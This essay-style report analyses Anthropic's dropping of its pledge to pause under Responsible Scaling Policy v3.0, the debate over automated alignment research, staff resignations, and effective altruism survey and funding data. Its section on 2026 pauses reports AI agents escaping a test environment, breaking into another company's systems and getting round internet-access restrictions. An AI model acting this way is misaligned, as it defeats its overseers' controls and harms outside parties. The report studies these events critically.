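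There may have been good reasons for the change. A company that is always second-best might struggle to attract researchers, pay for computing power or influence anyone. But Anthropic had never stated the intention publicly, so it never had to explain publicly why it gave it up. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether its beliefs or its aims changed.

### The pledge to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it later described in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

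The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, because it hoped to understand later models better as they came closer.

Part of this worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the need to meet level 3 led it to develop filters that check both requests and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example, and reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies became a foundation for laws in California,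 New York and the European Union. This is some of the best evidence for the founding argument, since a group without leading models would probably have had fewer imitators. But publishing a policy is much easier for a company than following it when that means stopping.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy has one list of measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

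Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments differ most on AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, AI-assisted monitoring of its own development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports that at least one independent expert will review. It also has commitments that apply only if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

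Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's reporting, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

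In its explanation, Anthropic said it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Results from a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, companies have released more powerful models. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, since researchers at the RAND Corporation had judged that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state attackers.

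Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on the new version. He said he had pushed for the change for about a year. He had helped devise such policies in 2023, and said a voluntary pause had never been one of their main goals. The early proposals included an escape clause for a company whose rivals kept racing. He thought that if Anthropic stopped alone on ambiguous evidence, people would mostly think it was raising a false alarm.

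He also reported enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were still below the higher thresholds and that its safeguards were on track, because the opposite conclusion would have required a pause. He didn't think the company had actually made unreasonable calls, but the admission is striking from someone who was defending it. A rule that tempts people to shade their measurements is a poor rule, but the temptation came from how much they had to lose by pausing. Anthropic removed that temptation by deciding that it wouldn't have to pause.

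The timing is also awkward because, according to Karnofsky, the leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He wanted to change the policy before the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon. Revising a stopping rule early is better than revising it on the day it applies. But this revision made life easier for the company, so it is weaker evidence of good faith than an inconvenient one would have been.

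In Karnofsky's favour, he already opposed one company pausing alone and did not adopt that view to save the business. He conceded that Anthropic had let people think its promise was firmer than it was. Employees and donors may have trusted the company because of that impression.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would now rely on its own judgement of whether the benefits exceeded the risks. But he thought openly breaking a commitment showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later. GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. Another critic had pointed out that a long pause could put the company out of business, while the evidence for one would almost always be ambiguous. The critic feared that Anthropic would therefore keep deciding to build.

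Anthropic has since strengthened the outside checks a little. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still keeps the recommendations for the industry in a separate section.

### Handing alignment research to AI

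Anthropic now hopes to solve the technical problems of AI safety partly by getting AI to do the research. Jan Leike, who had worked on using AI to help people judge AI since his time at DeepMind, left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. According to *The Breaking Point* (2025), he announced that his new team's work would include automated alignment research. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, so it might do years of research in months, just when more powerful systems make the results urgent.

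Ngo objects that a model that can design an alignment experiment, write the code and interpret the results can do the same for an experiment on making models more capable. He can easily imagine that such a programme, had it existed a few years earlier, would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He also suspects that Anthropic already relies on AI too haphazardly to tell reliably whether its current models are deceiving it, though he offers no measurement of this.

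Some research is also much harder to check than the rest. In a discussion of automated research, one participant described looking up how fast nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The participant thought the researchers who reported 1 millisecond had timed how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between the cells, and had wrongly assumed that it was reabsorbed when most of it drifted away.

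An AI trained on results that people can test may not learn to question assumptions like this. Researchers can usually check a conceptual flaw that it reports in a paper, but if it reports none, they have no way to verify that it hasn't missed one.

Another participant replied that biologists and capabilities researchers will have the same trouble, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve it. He expected AI to become good at the parts of alignment that resemble ordinary science at about the same time as it became good at those other fields. He was more worried about the parts that resemble philosophy, where people can't settle questions with an experiment or a proof.

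This is an encouraging sign that automation will work, but it doesn't help alignment get ahead of capabilities. A company can measure whether a new design makes training more efficient. If the hardest alignment questions have no comparable test, automated research will by default speed up capabilities more than alignment, the reverse of what alignment researchers originally set out to do.

### A letter, several pauses and an essay

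In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

An employee risks little by signing a letter that the company's founders have also signed, and this letter didn't require anyone to stop working. But it did ask for what a sincere believer in the argument for version 3.0 would want. Someone who thinks pausing alone is useless should want a government that can make everyone pause together. However, someone who merely wanted an excuse to carry on could also have signed it.

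The companies then paused some work themselves. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into another company's systems. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that it had stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again, this time including the training of its most capable models, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access.

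These pauses delayed the companies in a close race, and they show that a company can stop some work without waiting for its rivals. But they all came after systems had misbehaved. A carmaker with no concern about human extinction would also halt production if its cars' brakes failed. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop based on a test, before any accident.

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is a real concession, because outsiders with good access can contradict a company's account of its safety. But as in version 3.0, Anthropic offered to be more open on its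 own and to slow down only if others did too.

Ngo wants people to judge integrity by whether someone stands up to power, and he counts Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration as a partial example. The stand suggests that the company will make some sacrifices for a principle, though Ngo doesn't think it makes up for the company's part in the AI race.

### Who resigned

In August 2026 Ngo wrote that "not a single Anthropic employee has publicly resigned" over the company's decision to start advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. He took this as a sign that employees had gradually got used to the change.

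Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had already resigned publicly from Anthropic in February, though perhaps not for that reason. In a two-page letter, he warned that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) places him among at least four senior people who left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with public statements around the same time. In a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can't Hack It*, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "let our values govern our actions", but he gave no specifics. He left about two weeks before version 3.0 came out, so his letter can't have been a response to its publication.

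The clearest protest came in September, soon after Ngo's post. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his shares would have vested until he had been there for six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

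Coxon probably gave up a lot of money, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. But he joined only after Anthropic had published version 3.0, and long after it had begun to compete at the frontier. He was objecting to the race itself, not to Anthropic dropping a promise that had led him to join. His case therefore doesn't contradict Ngo's claim, read strictly, although the claim gives a misleading picture of how quiet the staff have been.

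Ngo's explanation for the silence is less certain. Employees who joined after the change had nothing to get used to, and some of the earlier ones may have agreed with it. Others had valuable shares, or thought they could do more good by staying. Many people who had lost faith in OpenAI, including Leike, had gone to Anthropic, and it wasn't obvious where else they could study the most capable models.

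Two senior colleagues confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Sam Marks, who had defended Christiano's choices in the discussion with Ngo, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

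These statements count against the theory that the fear is just marketing, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan for their product's worst danger. They don't settle whether the staff should be building that product. Hubinger and Marks may have weighed the founding argument and found it sound. But if Kulveit is right about how rewarding jobs shape beliefs, the job could have persuaded them instead, and they would feel just as sure.

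### Anthropic's weight in effective altruism

Some critics think Anthropic has become more important to effective altruism than the movement is to the company. Ngo has described Anthropic as implicitly the movement's cultural, financial and leadership centre, and he thinks the rest of the movement may end up mainly recruiting for the company. He also reported Oliver Habryka as saying that most of effective altruism's AI safety talent was at Anthropic, correcting his earlier report that Habryka had meant most of its talent overall.

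The correction matters because people who distribute malaria nets or campaign against factory farming don't work at Anthropic. Ngo hadn't tried to verify even the wider claim, and noted that the answer depends on how one measures talent. The narrower version is at least plausible. Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest funder, now works at Anthropic, as do Leike, Olah and Amanda Askell. 80,000 Hours has continued to recommend jobs at the company, which has annoyed some critics.

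The money could matter even more. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and has confidentially filed to go public. Nobody has published a full count of effective altruists' stakes in the company. But if people who intend to give to the movement's causes hold 1 per cent, their shares are worth almost $10 billion, or nearly 5,000 times MIRI's annual budget in 2016.

Ngo doubts that people working on AI safety could spend such sums well. He thinks able people are scarcer than money, that funders can't easily tell good research from bad even after it is done, and that there isn't enough trust in the field to distribute the money it already has. More money will also make people more dependent on those who own the shares.

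Michels thought money and salaried posts had made German socialist leaders cautious, and effective altruists are now in a similar position. They have friends at Anthropic, careers that lead there and donors whose fortunes depend on it, so they have reasons to avoid a quarrel with the company. Still, some of the sharpest criticism of version 3.0 came from people in or near the movement. It will be easier to judge how independent they are once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares and start giving the money away, because outsiders will be able to see whether any of it goes to groups that want the company to stop.

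## What surveys, budgets and headcounts show

If Anthropic's employees do give away their shares, much of the money may go to the effective altruism movement. The movement has surveyed its members every year or two since 2014, and its largest funder publishes a good deal about its grants. Data on where people work are much poorer.

Two small groups, .impact and Charity Science, released the first survey in May 2014, according to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* by Hurford, Reese and colleagues. The research organisation Rethink Priorities later took it over. Respondents volunteer, so the results depend partly on who shares the link. In 2017, Scott Alexander's blog, 80,000 Hours and a group that evaluates animal charities were among those that helped share it. The surveys are therefore better evidence about active members than about people on the fringes or who have left.

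### Changed minds or new members

In 2014, the EA Survey asked respondents to answer yes or no to each cause, and 579 supported work on poverty while 332 supported work on AI. The organisers then switched to a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. In 2017, 601 people (nearly 41 per cent) called poverty the top priority and 237 (about 16 per cent) chose AI, as McCormick (2017) reports in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*. The share who wanted to spend nothing on AI had fallen from about 16 per cent in the earlier surveys to 6 per cent. By 2024, AI had overtaken poverty as a top priority, by 35 per cent to 30, according to Pedersen and Moss in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*.

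The membership as a whole moved towards AI, but this could have happened without anyone changing their mind. To find out, Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Their percentages imply that 36 of these people raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level:

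net shift towards AI = (36 − 7) ÷ 184 = 15.8%

Of the 43 people who switched, 36 took up AI, whereas slightly careless answering alone should have produced a roughly even split. Over the same two years, 17 people stopped rating poverty that highly and 9 started to, so at least 19 of the 36 took up AI without dropping poverty below that level. The shift away from poverty was larger at the very top of the scale, where 35 people stopped calling it the top priority and only 11 started to.

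Newcomers can't explain the rise of AI as a cause in those years. In the 2017 survey, people who had heard of effective altruism in 2014 or later favoured AI less, and poverty more, than people who had heard of it earlier, so recruitment was, if anything, slowing the shift. Hurford and Barnett were cautious about this difference because the veterans might have been less interested in poverty from the start. In 2015, newcomers had been less interested in poverty than veterans.

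The 2019 survey covers more people but relies on their memories. Of 1,944 respondents, 42 per cent said they had changed their main cause since joining, and most of these had moved away from poverty, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 41 per cent chose the long-term future, and 55 per cent of those said they had changed cause. That means about 22 of every 100 respondents had switched to the long-term future, and 18 had favoured it from the start. The first number is a little too high because some people had switched from one long-term cause to another. Of those who chose poverty, 84 per cent had never changed cause.

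Both methods miss people who left. In 2019, respondents whose interest in the movement had fallen over the past year gave disagreement over causes as the second most common reason. One reader of a later survey said many friends and acquaintances had lost interest, partly because they saw the movement replacing concrete good with motivated speculation. If enough people like them stopped answering, AI would become more popular as a cause among the remaining respondents.

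### Engagement, and what else rose

The most committed members favour AI the most. In 2024, highly engaged respondents wanted to give 39 per cent of the movement's resources to long-term causes and 30 per cent to causes that help people alive now. Less engaged respondents wanted to give 30 and 46 per cent. Perhaps committed members have heard more of the arguments. They might also have adopted the opinions of the people who hire them, as Carla Zoe Cremer feared, or people who disagree might become less involved.

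In the 2020 survey, people's preferred causes were more clearly related to how engaged they were than to how long they had been in the movement. This counts somewhat against the idea that members come to favour AI just by hearing the arguments for long enough. The share of respondents who were highly engaged also rose from 44 per cent in 2019 to 55 per cent in 2022, which would have raised AI's average rating by itself. But AI became more popular among less engaged respondents too.

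Priorities also varied with where people lived and which groups they belonged to. In 2017, 63 per cent of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45 per cent elsewhere. In 2019, the odds of LessWrong members giving AI top priority were about 2.5 times those of other respondents. People who care about AI move to the Bay Area and read LessWrong, so neither figure shows that living there or reading the site changed anyone's mind. Rethink Charity also found that group memberships, gender, politics and the other traits it examined explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in how people rated causes. Most disagreement was therefore among people who were alike on these measures, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on conformity.

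Two other changes between 2022 and 2024 suggest that members did not drift toward AI mainly out of interest or for their careers. Animal welfare was the only other cause whose rating rose, and it has little to offer someone who wants absorbing mathematics or a high salary. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Members therefore rated AI more highly without becoming more attached to future generations, as one would expect if they had new evidence about AI rather than a new moral view. They had just seen ChatGPT appear and governments begin to discuss extinction.

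The movement's leaders had shifted further towards AI than its members. In a supplementary survey over the winter of 2023–24, about 600 people said how they would divide the movement's resources. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that, on average, they gave global health 30 per cent and AI 23 per cent. They wanted more for AI than the movement had spent in 2019, but less than its leaders had wanted that year. A donor who joined because of malaria could reasonably feel that the leaders had moved further towards AI than she had, even if most members were moving the same way.

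None of these surveys measures a move towards technical work, because "AI risk" includes both drafting treaties and studying neural networks.

### Where the money went

Members' donations changed more slowly than their opinions. In the 2017 survey, far-future organisations received the least money of any cause area, and an anti-malaria charity received the most. The questionnaire named only two far-future organisations, which may have lowered their total. The large sums for AI came from a few rich people, mainly through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

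Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

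*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. If that total counts money in the same way as the figure for technical AI safety and related work, that work received at most about 35 per cent of it. In 2026 the same work should receive about as much as all causes did in 2025. Not all the growth is in AI, since spending on biosecurity has also risen, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

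Much less of this money may go to technical research than the totals suggest. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, a LessWrong contributor went through Open Philanthropy's public list of grants and found only $28 million for technical safety that year. About $19 million of that, or 68 per cent, went to tests and benchmarks, which measure what models can do or how they behave. The remaining $9 million or so covered everything else, including research on how neural networks work and attempts to give models the right values. Excluding tests and benchmarks, technical funding had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

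The $168 million is larger than the $28 million mainly because it includes security and the training of newcomers, and covers the whole year. The contributor also spent only a few hours on the count, sorted most grants by their names and warned that some were certainly in the wrong category. Even if the count was off by half, research on how to align a model would still have received a small share of the money. The contributor's complaint was that very few grants directly aimed to make AI systems safe, not that Open Philanthropy was too fond of technical puzzles.

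### Technical research, policy and advocacy

Campos and Schiff say that philanthropy in this field is unusually focused on technical issues. They base this on the field's history. Its founders presented the danger as a set of problems for researchers to solve, while campaigners on climate and animal welfare presented their causes early on as problems for society. People can change what they eat or join a march, but they can't contribute much to advanced computer science, so the public had little to do in this field.

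This is a good account of how the field began, and the grants to MIRI and OpenAI fit it. But to show that the focus is unusual, someone would have to sort the grants into technical and social work and compare the technical share with a figure from another field, such as the share of climate philanthropy that pays for engineering. Campos and Schiff do neither. They also say that after ChatGPT the field moved much of its attention to policy and that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants.

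Open Philanthropy had funded some policy work much earlier. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it lists support for GovAI, for a Washington research centre called CSET and for scholarships. It later gave the RAND Corporation $6 million, which RAND's president used for a centre on technology and security policy. That gift was about a fifth of the $28 million that the LessWrong contributor counted for technical safety.

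The funder had a reason for going slowly. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, asked whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI would help or harm. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that, because of this uncertainty, its early policy grants supported academic research, among other things. Muehlhauser wrote about the problem at the time, so the funder didn't invent this explanation later in response to critics.

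But the same uncertainty applied to technical work, and Open Philanthropy still funded OpenAI and MIRI. It seems to have tolerated doubts about technical projects more readily than about laws, much as Katja Grace found in her conversations. That would be a bias towards technical solutions, but people could have it while still trying to save the world.

The claim is therefore well founded for the early years but unproven for the present. Reliable figures for how the field's grants now divide between research and policy are hard to find, and figures for public advocacy, such as protests and campaigns for a pause, are even harder to find. The grants needed to test the claim are grouped with others under headings such as "governance" and "field-building".

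### Who does the work

The estimate of 300 technical safety researchers against 100,000 people in machine learning is too rough to measure growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made it in 2023. He took the first number from an earlier estimate and thought it generous. He reached the second by assuming that the whole field was at least three times as large as the 30,000 people who had attended one machine learning conference in 2021.

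Aschenbrenner's figures also leave out people who work on laws and institutions, so they can't show whether the community moved from technical research to policy. A good recent count that separates the two is hard to find, as is a series that uses the same definition each year. The Lightcone team member who spoke of a hundredfold increase in alignment researchers was giving an impression.

The most useful figure for judging the charge of reversal would be the share of people who trained in safety research and went on to make AI more capable. Programmes such as MATS could in principle calculate it, but this report has no reliable figure. It would depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a programme has 100 graduates, of whom 60 work at universities or charities, 25 on safety teams at AI companies and 10 on capabilities, while 5 don't reply. The programme could report that 10 per cent do capabilities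 research. A critic who thinks safety teams help companies sell stronger models could count those teams too and say 35 per cent, or up to 40 if the five who didn't reply do either kind of work.

This report also lacks a reliable count of how many posts on LessWrong or the EA Forum concern AI. Such a count would show what people discuss, but not whether longtime members had lost interest in other subjects. LessWrong could fill up with posts about AI because longtime members' interests changed, or because thousands of new researchers needed somewhere to publish.

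### What the figures can bear

The main series use different questions, samples and categories, so only a few of the rows below are directly comparable.

| Measure | Year | Sample or coverage | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the cause a top priority | 2017 | About 1,500 respondents | AI 16%, poverty 41% | McCormick |
| Called the cause a top priority | 2024 | About 1,850 respondents | AI 35%, poverty 30% | Pedersen and Moss |
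| Net change in top or near-top ratings | 2015–17 | The same 184 people | AI +29, poverty −8 | Hurford and Barnett |
| Changed main cause since joining | 2019 | 1,944 respondents | 42% | Rethink Charity |
| Preferred share of resources | 2023–24 | About 600 respondents | AI 23%, global health 30% | Elsey and Moss |
| Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk | To 2023 | Running total | $330 million | Campos and Schiff |
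| Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants | 2024, to October | One reader's sorting of public grants | $28 million | *Brief analysis* |
| Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Coefficient Giving; 2026 is a forecast | $168 million, $351 million, over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Giving to all causes | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Berger |
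| Technical safety researchers | 2023 | Rough estimate | 300, against 100,000 or more in machine learning | Aschenbrenner |

The firmest evidence that individuals changed their minds comes from the 184 people who answered twice, but their answers only run to 2017, before most of the money arrived and before AI companies hired many safety researchers. Someone would have to follow the same people through the years after ChatGPT's release to learn whether they changed their priorities before or after taking a job in the field.

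The figures are also weak evidence of motives, and many projects fit more than one category. For example, a charity's staff do technical work when they test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but a government may use the result to decide whether a company can release the model.

AI companies disclose little about what they spend on safety, and that spending could change estimates of how much of the field's money goes to technical work. Suppose foundations spend $500 million a year, split equally between technical research and policy, and companies spend another $500 million on technical safety. Technical work would then receive 75 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent of the grants. If companies did publish figures, they would have to decide what counts as safety, and a company that wanted to look responsible would have a reason to define it broadly.
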